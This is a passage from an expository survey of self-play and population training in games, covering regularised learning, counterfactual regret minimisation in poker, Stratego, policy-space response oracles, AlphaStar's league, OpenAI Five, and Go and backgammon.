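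The other approach, regularisation towards a reference strategy, has gone further in large games. It changes the game itself, by charging each player a penalty for straying from the reference. (Follow-the-regularised-leader also contains a penalty, but there the accumulated payoffs keep growing while the penalty stays the same size, so its influence fades.) If the reference in matching pennies is $x = y = 0$ and the penalty has strength $\alpha$, the update becomes

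$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1(y + \alpha x) \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1(x - \alpha y)$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance by $(1 - 0.1\alpha)^2 + 0.01$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ this factor is 0.9704, so the players spiral inwards. With $\alpha = 0.04$ it is about 1.002, and they spiral outwards again. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers the factor to about 0.9993, so even this weaker penalty works. Larger steps therefore need a stronger penalty.

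But the reference is usually not at the equilibrium. If it is at $x = 1$, $y = 0$, a distance of 1 from equilibrium, and $\alpha$ is still 0.2, the players settle about 0.2 away from the true equilibrium because the penalty pulls them toward the reference. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms, with a stronger penalty speeding up convergence but moving the point that the players converge to. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method with a fixed reference, is for this reason guaranteed to reach only a nearby equilibrium, and its exploitability stays above zero.

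Moving the reference solves this. Each time the players settle, the point they reach becomes the new reference, and learning starts again. In the example, the distance to equilibrium falls from 1 to about 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and L., 2025) proves that, for one method of repeatedly updating the reference, each round brings the strategy strictly closer to equilibrium. Slowly weakening the penalty also works.

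Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD. They demonstrate it on matching pennies, starting from a reference far from equilibrium, in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. At the first resting point, one player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Repeating the calculation with each resting point as the next reference gives roughly 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%, and after that both are within a percentage point of 50%.

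### Poker: averaging with a measured result

Low regret has had its clearest success in poker. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) keeps a separate tally for each move in every situation the player can tell apart, such as holding two kings after the opponent has raised. The tally records how much more the move would have earned than the player's actual mixture of moves did. CFR weights each situation by how likely chance and the opponent were to bring it about, as though the player had been trying to get there.

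The player then chooses moves in proportion to their positive tallies. If raising has 6, calling has 2 and folding has −3, the player raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. Keeping regret low in every situation keeps it low for the whole game, so the average strategy approaches equilibrium. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds of updates. A variant called CFR+ resets negative tallies to zero and gives later rounds more weight in the average. In practice, its error shrinks at about $1/T$.

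As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ in 2015 to build Cepheus, which plays two-player limit Texas hold'em, a game with about $3 \times 10^{17}$ states. The exploitability of Cepheus, which is the average amount a perfect opponent would win from it, is below a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. This limit is much better evidence than any number of victories over strong players, because it applies to every possible opponent.

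CFR in this form has to visit the whole game, so it can't be used on much larger games. Neural versions replace the table of tallies with a network that estimates them, but the results are less reliable. In *BluffJAX* (2026), one such method, Deep CFR, came close to equilibrium after 100 rounds in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, but struggled in Leduc poker, which is larger but still tiny. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, attribute part of the problem to sampling. The most direct way to learn the tallies from played games has to correct for how unlikely each game was, and in long games these corrections make the estimates very noisy.

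### Stratego: regularisation with match results

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are over $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in Texas hold'em, so poker methods that involve reasoning about every hand an opponent might hold don't work for Stratego.

DeepNash, the Stratego program that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind, trains a network with R-NaD and uses no search during play. After a fixed number of training steps, the current strategy becomes the next reference, phased in gradually. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's rankings. It also won over 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs, though it had never trained against them.

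Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as converging to an approximate equilibrium. They have a proof that R-NaD converges in small games, but they could not check whether DeepNash had converged in Stratego, because finding a best response there is intractable. Instead, they measured its performance against the people and programs available to them.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger player, Ataraxos. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Training cost a few thousand dollars and used about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash. By 2026 the same techniques had also produced wins in all four 50-game series against three of the top four players of Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side.

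The main idea in Ataraxos is the balance between penalty and step size from the matching pennies example. The penalty starts strong and the updates start large, then both shrink together during training. The move network's reference is always a player that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too slowly left the network underdeveloped. Weakening it too fast brought quick gains, but the network then stopped mixing its moves, lost much of its ability to keep learning, and was often easy to exploit.

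Ataraxos plays with its latest network rather than an average of its past strategies. Before each move, it also runs a search that amounts to one more regularised update to that network's strategy.

The match against Niemeijer also tested Ataraxos for weaknesses to some extent. He knew that it would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and earned $100 for each win. But one person has little chance of finding a rare flaw in 20 games, while a trained adversary can play millions. *FootsiesGym* (2026) uses such adversaries to test systems that play a simple fighting game.

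### Are plain policy gradients good enough?

For about a decade, most researchers held that ordinary policy-gradient self-play was unsound in games with hidden information, and that developers needed methods built on fictitious play, CFR or growing populations of strategies. Rudolph and colleagues challenged this in 2025, pointing out that methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) already limit the size of each update and include a bonus for random play, which acts much like a penalty for straying from uniformly random play. In their view, PPO did badly in earlier comparisons because researchers set the bonus too low, at levels that suit single-player tasks.

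To test this, they wrote code that computes exact exploitability for five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million distinguishable situations. Over about 7,000 training runs, they compared three generic policy-gradient methods with four specialised ones: NFSP, R-NaD, a CFR-based method and a population-based one. None of the specialised methods outperformed the generic ones overall, and most did clearly worse.

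Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. Four of the five games resemble one another. They tried one version of each specialised approach, although dozens exist, and stopped every run at 10 million steps, when most methods still seemed to be improving. They also tuned the methods themselves while expecting the generic ones to win, which is why they published every run.

Later work mostly supports them, with some complications. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) trained several methods on a small takeover auction. PPG, a relative of PPO, reached an exploitability of 0.0007. PPO averaged 0.031, with a spread between runs almost as large. A method labelled "deep policy gradient" stalled near 0.37, and NFSP did not converge in the time allowed. Policy-gradient methods therefore produced both the best result and some of the worst in the same game.

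Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in how PPO estimates whether a move was good. The estimate depends partly on what happened afterwards, including the player's own later random choices. In a single-player task that randomness fades as the player improves, but an equilibrium strategy in poker has to keep randomizing, so the noise never goes away. Fan and Farina replaced the sampled later choices with an average over all the choices the player might have made, which lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of the standard methods. For CFR, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, report a neural version that converges faster than other neural methods of its kind and plays better in a large poker game. Rudolph and colleagues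 did not include it in their comparison.

The choice of reference also matters. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) argue in *EMAgnet* that a uniform reference wastes effort in games where most moves are terrible, because it keeps pulling the player back towards those moves. Their reference is instead a running average of the network's own weights, so it follows the player with a delay and gradually drops moves the player has abandoned. They tested this on variants of small games in which a player must steer across a grid to reach the square for its chosen move, and forfeits if it runs out of time. The table gives exploitability for the latest network and for the averaged one, over 24 runs.

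| Game | Latest network | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Goofspiel (a bidding game) | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Goofspiel with steering | 0.280 | 0.105 |

Averaging networks' weights is different from averaging their strategies. If one network plays rock and another plays paper, a network with the average of their weights need not play each half the time. No theorem about regret covers weight averaging, but in these games it usually helped, or at least did no harm. Sokota and colleagues also found that in Stratego the averaged network was at least as strong as the latest one and varied less between runs.

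A well-tuned policy-gradient method with enough regularisation now looks like a sensible default. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to a real-time strategy game. Self-play without regularisation still cycles through strategies, for the reasons already given.

### Where the guarantees stop

The convergence proofs mostly assume that a player can adjust its strategy in one situation without affecting the others, and that it knows the exact value of each move. Neither assumption holds for a neural network. A change that improves the network's play with two kings may also alter its play with two queens, and the network estimates values from a sample of games. Fictitious play requires an exact best reply, but training supplies only an approximate one. R-NaD's proof assumes that the players fully converge before the reference strategy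 changes, whereas DeepNash changes it on a schedule.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that older proofs for regularised methods apply to strategies written as probabilities over complete plans or sequences of moves, while a recent proof covers strategies that give separate probabilities in each situation, as networks do. Fan and Farina cite a proof that regularised policy gradient gets within any chosen distance of equilibrium in a time that grows polynomially with the number of states. But in a game with as many states as Stratego, even a polynomial bound is too large to give practical assurance. Low exploitability in a large neural system therefore has to be tested rather than inferred from the training method.

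More of the theory fails when payoffs are not zero-sum. Low regret then leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that such a pattern can consist entirely of moves that are worse than another available move no matter what the opponent does.

Fictitious play can also fail. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes the first example, a variation on rock-paper-scissors that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, but in a tie both players get 0. Unless the players start with the same move, they cycle through the six combinations in which somebody wins. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so any single run becomes a tiny part of the record. In Shapley's game,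 each stay at one combination comes to last about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest stay always makes up nearly a third of the whole record, so the average of past play never settles.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a general test for whether cycles like this one are stable. Roughly, a cycle is stable if players who start near it are drawn into it and small disturbances don't knock them out. The test uses a list of the total payoff that each move would have earned so far. One lap of the cycle multiplies this list by a fixed matrix. The cycle is stable if one eigenvalue of the matrix (the factor by which it stretches a particular list) is larger in size than all the others, and the matching list makes the players go through the same moves in the same order. The length of each lap grows by this factor, which is always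 above 1. For Shapley's game it is about 9.9, or 1.47 to the sixth power.

The test runs quickly for any given cycle, though finding the cycles in a large game may still be hard. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle is stable under a continuous-time form of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, a smoothed rule closely related to policy gradient, so smoothing a learner's choices in this way will not get it out of a stable cycle. If any player who steps off the cycle always does worse, the cycle is stable whatever the exact payoffs are. Cycles of only four combinations, like the one in matching pennies, are a special case in which the average still reaches an equilibrium.

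Outside zero-sum games, players may be better off not reaching the equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou recount a result by Kleinberg and colleagues about a family of three-player games, each with a single equilibrium and a stable cycle of six strategy combinations. The players earn more by following the cycle than they would at the equilibrium, and the difference has no upper limit across the family.

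## Training against a population of opponents

Besides changing how a player learns, developers can change whom it learns against. In population training, they keep a set of opponents and train each new version against that set instead of only the latest version. A rock-paper-scissors player that has to do well against rock, paper and scissors at once gains nothing by switching from one move to another. Real games have far more than three styles, so how well this works depends heavily on how many opponents the population holds and how developers pick them.

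### Games shaped like spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the number of opponents needed depends on how good the players already are. In the games people enjoy, practice improves results, so these games have a strong transitive part. At ordinary levels, they also have many styles that counter one another. Fewer styles exist near perfect play, because few strategies are that good, and at the very bottom, because losing to everybody takes deliberate effort. If height stands for skill and width for the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, the game looks like a spinning top. The studies of human chess and xiangqi described earlier tested this picture.

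Cycles among strategies of middling skill can be enormously long. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits through its moves before a win or a loss becomes impossible. They prove that for any table of wins, draws and losses among $2^n$ strategies, such a game contains strategies that produce that table. In one such table, each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last, so the game contains a cycle of length $2^n$.

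The proof gives each of the $2^n$ strategies its own number and a copy of the table. When two strategies meet, each encodes its number in its opening moves and reads the other's. Both then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose.

In Go, players can convey information through the order in which they place their stones. The 361 points of the board can be split into two halves of 180, with the centre point left over. Black fills one half and White the other, so nobody captures anything, and each player can fill its half in any of $180!$ orders. The choice of order conveys $\log_2(180!)$ bits, a little over 1,000. After 360 moves the board looks the same whatever the order was. Black then resigns if the table lists Black as the loser, and otherwise plays the centre point and wins. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, a number with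 302 digits. Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 players. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first move ends the game, but it still has a cycle of three strategies, so the theorem gives only a minimum.

These strategies are terrible at Go, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely ever to play them. The theorem therefore proves that a game can contain huge cycles, but not that a learner will encounter them. Czarnecki and colleagues advise against trying to cover every cycle among weak strategies, because there are far too many ways to lose.

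### How good is the evidence for the shape?

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning top directly in eight small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently, so they sampled about 1,000 players per game. The players were standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and some searched for ways to lose.

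They then sorted the players by Nash clustering, which groups the players that a Nash equilibrium uses, removes them, and repeats the process with those who remain. Sanjaya and colleagues later applied the same method to human chess. In all eight games, the clusters were largest among players of middling strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest. A ninth table, of results between StarCraft players from DeepMind's AlphaStar project, showed the same pattern.

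Some other games did not have the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, two players divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Blotto's clusters kept growing with strength, because a player that favours any battlefield is predictable, so the best strategy mixes over every rearrangement of its troops. Kuhn poker, the three-card game from the previous section, also looked more like Blotto. So in games with hidden information, a learner may need the most variety near the top.

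How the team sampled players could account for some of the narrowing. A random seed affects a search program only when the search finds no answer within its depth. Programs that search deeply therefore tend to play alike whatever their seeds, and the team removed duplicates. The team also points out a different bias in the StarCraft table, whose weakest players look hopeless partly because the project trained every later player to beat them.

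In its appendix, "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also reports the spinning-top shape in random games, generated by giving each player a rating from a bell curve and adding random noise to each pairing. Most of these ratings lie near the middle, so that is where noise can turn the most close pairings into cycles. The shape may therefore reflect where most strategies lie, as well as anything special about games that people enjoy. It could still matter for training in either case, since a learner has to get through the crowded middle.

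### How many opponents are enough

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a population includes every member of a Nash cluster, a newcomer that beats everyone in the population must belong to a higher cluster. It cannot belong to the same cluster, because it would already be in the population and would have to beat itself. It also cannot belong to a lower cluster. The clusters are ordered so that the best mixture of a higher cluster's members at least breaks even against any member of a lower cluster, but a newcomer that beat every member of the higher cluster would also beat every mixture of them.

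The invented game from earlier, with a style bonus of 3, shows why coverage matters. To beat a population of one rock, one paper and one scissors player, all rated 0, a newcomer needs a rating above 3, because one of them counters its style. But a scissors player rated −2.9 can beat a population made up only of paper players rated 0. The guarantee also holds for only one step, because replacing an old member with the newcomer may leave the population without one of the styles.

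"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested the effect of population size by running a simple learning rule on players sampled from each game. The rule starts with a population of the *k* weakest players and repeatedly replaces the oldest member with the weakest available player that beats the current population on average. With a small *k*, learning cycled in every real game. Larger populations got stronger before they became stuck in a cycle, and above some critical size, learning reached the strongest players in almost every case. No population size prevented cycling in the disc game, which is purely cyclic, while a population of one was enough in a game that followed Elo's formula exactly.

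This is difficult to apply for three reasons. First, nobody knows the critical size in advance, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that finding it would require going through the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game. Second, the learning rule picks each newcomer from an existing list of about 1,000 players, whereas a real training run has to discover one and may fail. However, the rule always picks the weakest suitable player, which makes the test harsher. Third, the rule requires a newcomer to beat the population on average, while the theorem requires it to beat every member, so the experiment does not test the theorem directly.

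A learner may need fewer opponents if it starts high up the spinning top, which it can do by searching during play or imitating human experts.

### Choosing opponents by equilibrium

The simplest population is a collection of old checkpoints. In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew described a version used in evolutionary computing, a "hall of fame" that saves the champion of each generation and tests newcomers against a sample of past champions. But in the predator and prey experiments that Miconi recounts, creatures evolved against such an archive sometimes lost to creatures evolved without one. Fictitious self-play works similarly, weighting every earlier version equally.

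Equal weights waste training on opponents that no longer matter. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the weights by solving a small game. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A-PSRO*, describe the loop, which for a symmetric game comes to this:

1. Record the average result between every pair of strategies in the population.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of that table, which gives each strategy a weight.
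3. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against the weighted mixture.
4. Add it to the population and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock adds paper next. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the population then adds scissors. The equilibrium is now to play each a third of the time. No reply can beat that mix, so the loop can stop with three strategies. Ordinary self-play would have gone back to rock after scissors, and fictitious play would have added paper three times before trying scissors.

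The weights protect only against members of the population. After the second round above, PSRO's mixture plays only paper and has an exploitability of 1. The same two strategies, mixed as one third rock and two thirds paper, would have an exploitability of only 1/3. A PSRO population can therefore grow for a while without becoming harder to exploit. It also takes more computation as it grows, because each addition needs its own training run and 100 members make 4,950 pairings.

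Hu and colleagues deal with the first problem by taking a small step from the current mixture in whichever direction lowers exploitability most. If the current mixture is always paper, their method adds some rock, which defends against scissors, whereas standard PSRO adds scissors. They prove that a helpful step exists unless the mixture is already an equilibrium, and they report much lower exploitability than with earlier versions of PSRO. But the method has to check every pure strategy at each step, which is possible for a payoff table but not for StarCraft.

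### Rewarding specialists

Many variants of PSRO try to make the population more diverse. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed one called rectified Nash response. It trains an improved copy of each strategy that has weight in the equilibrium, but only against the opponents that the original already beats or ties. The aim is to build on each strategy's strengths and ignore its weaknesses.

The disc game shows why a player might train against opponents it already beats. Training rock against paper, which beats it, makes it more like scissors. If all three styles train against the one that beats them, they drift towards the centre of the disc, where everybody ties. Training rock against scissors pushes it outwards, so it wins by more. Standard PSRO stops as soon as it has three players spaced round the centre, even if they win by tiny margins, because their mixture is already an equilibrium. Balduzzi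 and colleagues want a population that can also exploit weak opponents.

"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" tested rectified policy-space response oracles (PSRO) on Blotto with three areas and ten coins, and on differentiable Lotto, a smooth variant of it. The paper compared methods by relative population performance, the expected score when two populations meet and each plays its best mixture of members. With the same number of training runs, rectified PSRO beat standard PSRO, a version of PSRO that weights all members equally, and self-play, which came last.

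Self-play did poorly partly because it was scored on the single player it outputs, and a single player is easy to counter in Blotto. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every player that self-play had produced and treated them as a population, that population slightly outperformed both standard PSRO and the equal-weights version in Blotto, though it still came last in Lotto. In Blotto, keeping the old versions available at test time seems to have mattered more than training against them.

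Rewarding specialists can also make a method miss a better strategy. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat each of the other three by 0.3, it would be the only equilibrium strategy. Starting from rock, the rectified method adds paper and then scissors, because each beats the previous move by 1, while the fourth move would win by only 0.3. Once the population contains all three, rock trains against itself and scissors. Rock earns 0 and 1 against those two, while the fourth move earns 0.3 against each, so the best reply is rock again. The same happens with paper and scissors, so the method never finds the fourth move. Standard PSRO would add it next, because it earns 0.3 against an equal mixture of the three, while every other move earns 0. Balduzzi and colleagues warn of a related failure, in which the population fills up with specialists that each exploit only one opponent.

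### AlphaStar's league

The best-known system trained against a population of opponents is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. In the game, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases, in real time and without seeing most of what the other is doing. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as full of strategies and counter-strategies that form cycles.

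AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate human StarCraft II players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve copies, divided among three roles, then trained against one another for 44 days in a league, regularly adding frozen checkpoints of themselves to it. By the end, the league held almost 900 players.

The main agents, one per race, were the ones meant to play people. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league, facing difficult ones more often. The other 15% were against past exploiters and past main agents they could no longer beat. The main agents were never reset.

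Each race also had one **main exploiter**, which trained only to beat the main agents. If the current main agents were too strong to learn from, the exploiter trained against their older checkpoints. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league. The exploiter then restarted from the original human-imitating network to find another weakness.

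**League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. Each trained against all past players and added a copy of itself to the league once it beat every one of them in over 70% of games, or when it reached a time limit. After each addition, it had a 25% chance of starting over.

The rule for favouring difficult opponents is called prioritised fictitious self-play. If the learner beats opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, it meets $B$ with probability

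$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

If the learner beats three opponents 100%, 80% and 40% of the time, then with $p = 2$ it never plays the first, plays the second in 10% of games and plays the third in 90%. This weighting helps when only a few opponents have found a real weakness. If opponents were sampled uniformly from 900 players, the learner would meet a single dangerous exploiter about once in 900 games, and losing to it would barely change the learner's overall win rate. For learners that are losing badly, the league uses $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents near their own level.

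*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) says that the main agent in a league has to beat everyone. PSRO instead trains the learner against the equilibrium mixture, which may leave out most of the population.

### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in a simpler setting, with one map and only Protoss players. The first comparison has no exploiters and varies only how the main agent's opponents are chosen. The last column gives the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

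| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against the past |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half hardest past | 1,540 | 71% |

Adding past opponents to plain self-play raises Elo by only 21 points, which on the scale used here means winning about 52% of games. Training only on past opponents gives a much lower rating, probably because so many of those games are easy wins. Nearly all of the mixture's benefit appears in the last column rather than in the rating. Agents trained by plain self-play typically had some ancestor that beat them more than half the time, while agents trained on the mixture did not.

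The second comparison adds the exploiters.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

The full league's gain of 284 Elo points corresponds to winning about 76% of games against the version without exploiters. The test may overstate this gain somewhat, because 40 of the 57 players used to measure Elo came from a full league with exploiters, and agents trained in such a league had practised against similar opponents.

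Human data helped more than the league did. Without it, training reached an Elo of 149, far below the 936 of a network that only imitated people. Training that started from the imitation network reached 1,020. A penalty for straying from that network, the same device as regularisation towards a reference strategy, added another 380 points, more than both kinds of exploiter together. This fits the idea that a good starting point spares a learner the widest part of the spinning top. Vinyals and colleagues also give a simpler reason, that a player that knows only ground units will almost never happen to take the thousands of correct steps needed to build and use an air force.

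### Did the league stop cycling?

Judged by games within the league, training mostly produced real progress. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player won at least 70% of its games against the next. About 3,000,000 involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Part of that gap exists because a single exploiter is enough to put a cycle in the larger group. But newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, and the equilibrium of the whole league put most of its weight on recent players.

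The exploiters' results give some evidence of progress in the third sense, being hard to exploit. Main exploiters did worse as training went on, so weaknesses in the main agents had become harder to find. Timbers and colleagues recommend a similar measurement. The main agents also improved against 17 held-out strategies that the team had chosen by hand, such as an early cannon rush. But each exploiter had limited training time and started from the same human-imitating network, so the exploiters could have missed weaknesses that appear only in play far from human play.

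AlphaStar's final Protoss, Terran and Zerg agents each played 30 games against people on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and won 25, 18 and 18 respectively. Their ratings put them above 99.8% of ranked players. The opponents did not know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues state that tests under these conditions do not measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people could play it repeatedly. They had stopped an earlier round of tests because players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's.

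An earlier version of AlphaStar did face someone who could study it. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that in the games against MaNa it sometimes sustained over 500 precise actions a minute in combat, faster than any human in the matches he examined, so speed may explain much of its success. In January 2019 MaNa beat a new version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. He kept threatening its base with a flying transport. According to a commenter in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, it reacted the same way every time, which made it easy to exploit.

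Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The new version may have struggled with the camera, it had only half the training time of the versions that had beaten MaNa, or AlphaStar had such flaws all along and MaNa needed a few games to find one. He thinks the first two mattered most, but one game isn't enough to tell how much each one mattered. The loss is also weak evidence about the final version, which trained in a redesigned league and played under stricter speed limits.

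### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, trained against a much simpler population. It played about 80% of its training games against its current version and the other 20% against past versions, with no exploiters. OpenAI included the past versions to keep it from forgetting how to beat older strategies.

OpenAI Five lost to human players at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in 2018, according to Synced (2019). A later version beat a professional team and, according to Vinyals and colleagues, 99.4% of online players, though with simplified rules and a restricted choice of characters. People still found ways to exploit it. Czarnecki and colleagues cite those exploits as an example of how training can produce a strategy that beats the opponents it is required to beat but is still weak against others.

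### What a league costs, and newer uses of populations

Nine of AlphaStar's twelve learners were exploiters that would never play a ranked game, and each used as much hardware as a main agent. Zhang and colleagues also point out that having three agent types greatly increases the resources needed for training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to copy the league while generating games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learning from them at 1/30. A faithful copy did not succeed at that scale, and the developers had to introduce new kinds of league member and make other changes.

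More recent evidence weakens the case for using a population by default. In the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, the population-based method did no better overall than ordinary policy gradients. Their games were small and their runs short, which may especially disadvantage methods that train one opponent after another. In StarCraft, unlike in those games, a learner can easily finish training without meeting an important strategy, a problem that an exploiter might help with but regularisation doesn't.

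*AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses a population for another purpose, to teach a poker player to exploit bad opponents. An equilibrium strategy wins less than it could against someone who folds too often. The player therefore sees a record of earlier hands and trains against three groups: a league of its strongest versions, hand-written players with deliberate faults such as too much aggression, and a long archive of its own checkpoints. The league is meant to keep it robust. The archive is useful because the player cycles through different styles during training, and its old versions make mistakes that nobody thought to write by hand.

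## Go: steady improvement that left a lasting weakness

The best-known successes of self-play used neither a league nor exploiters. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started from random moves and learned Go only by playing itself. After three days it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Such programs have improved for years with little sign of cycling through strategies. Yet KataGo, the strongest public Go program, lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

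### Search gives the network a better player to imitate

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A connected group of stones comes off the board once the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

For any position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program could choose moves from those probabilities alone, but it plays far better if it searches first. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it.

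The method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one step at a time. From each position it follows the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average estimate found so far after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for that move, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ is a constant. $Q(a)$ favours moves that have turned out well, while the rest of the formula favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the network's estimate of that position into $Q(a)$ for every move on the path.

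Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the positions they lead to are worth −0.2, 0 and 0.5. With $c = 1$ in the formula and untried moves valued at 0, a 100-step search tries the three moves 8, 5 and 87 times. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards 8%, 5% and 87%. The next search starts from these better guesses, so it spends fewer steps on weak moves and searches further along the good lines.

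In basic self-play, a network learns only which moves came before a win against a copy of itself. Search also compares moves that neither side played, so the network gets a detailed correction at every position.

The network learns to estimate who will win from the results of finished games, which the rules alone determine. Near the end of a game, the search can reach final positions and find the exact results. Learning to predict these lets the network judge slightly earlier positions correctly, and accurate estimates spread backwards through the game. People solve small games exactly by working backwards in this way through every position.

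Go's rules also help. Both players see the whole board, so the game has an equilibrium in which neither randomizes. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, which is why learners cycle between strategies in that game. Go also seems to have a strong transitive component. AlphaGo Zero had two further safeguards. It trained on its latest 500,000 games, which came from many versions of the network, and a new network replaced the current best only if it won 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and still improved.

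All of this improves play only in the positions that come up during self-play. Solving Go exactly would require correct values for every position, but self-play supplies examples only from games between similar players.

### Why backgammon worked earlier

Self-play had already succeeded in backgammon. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a small neural network that estimated the chance of winning from a given position. After each move, training shifted the previous position's estimate towards the new position's estimate. At the end of the game, it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. After up to 1.5 million games against itself, the program came close to the best human players.

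The same method gave weaker results in other games, and the usual explanation is that backgammon has dice. Dice lead even a player with rigid habits into a wide range of positions. They also let the weaker side win sometimes, so the program can still learn from uneven games, and they keep the game moving until someone finishes.

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair questioned in 1998 how much credit the learning method deserved. They began with a network whose weights were all zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and had the two play a few games. If the challenger did well enough, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds of this crude procedure, the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program that Tesauro had written. Pollack and Blair concluded that much of the success came from backgammon itself, partly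 because a lead can always be reversed, so two players can't settle into a stalemate. Tesauro replied that their player was much weaker than TD-Gammon. Both seem to be right, because backgammon makes it easy for self-play to start improving and a good learning method produces a stronger player.

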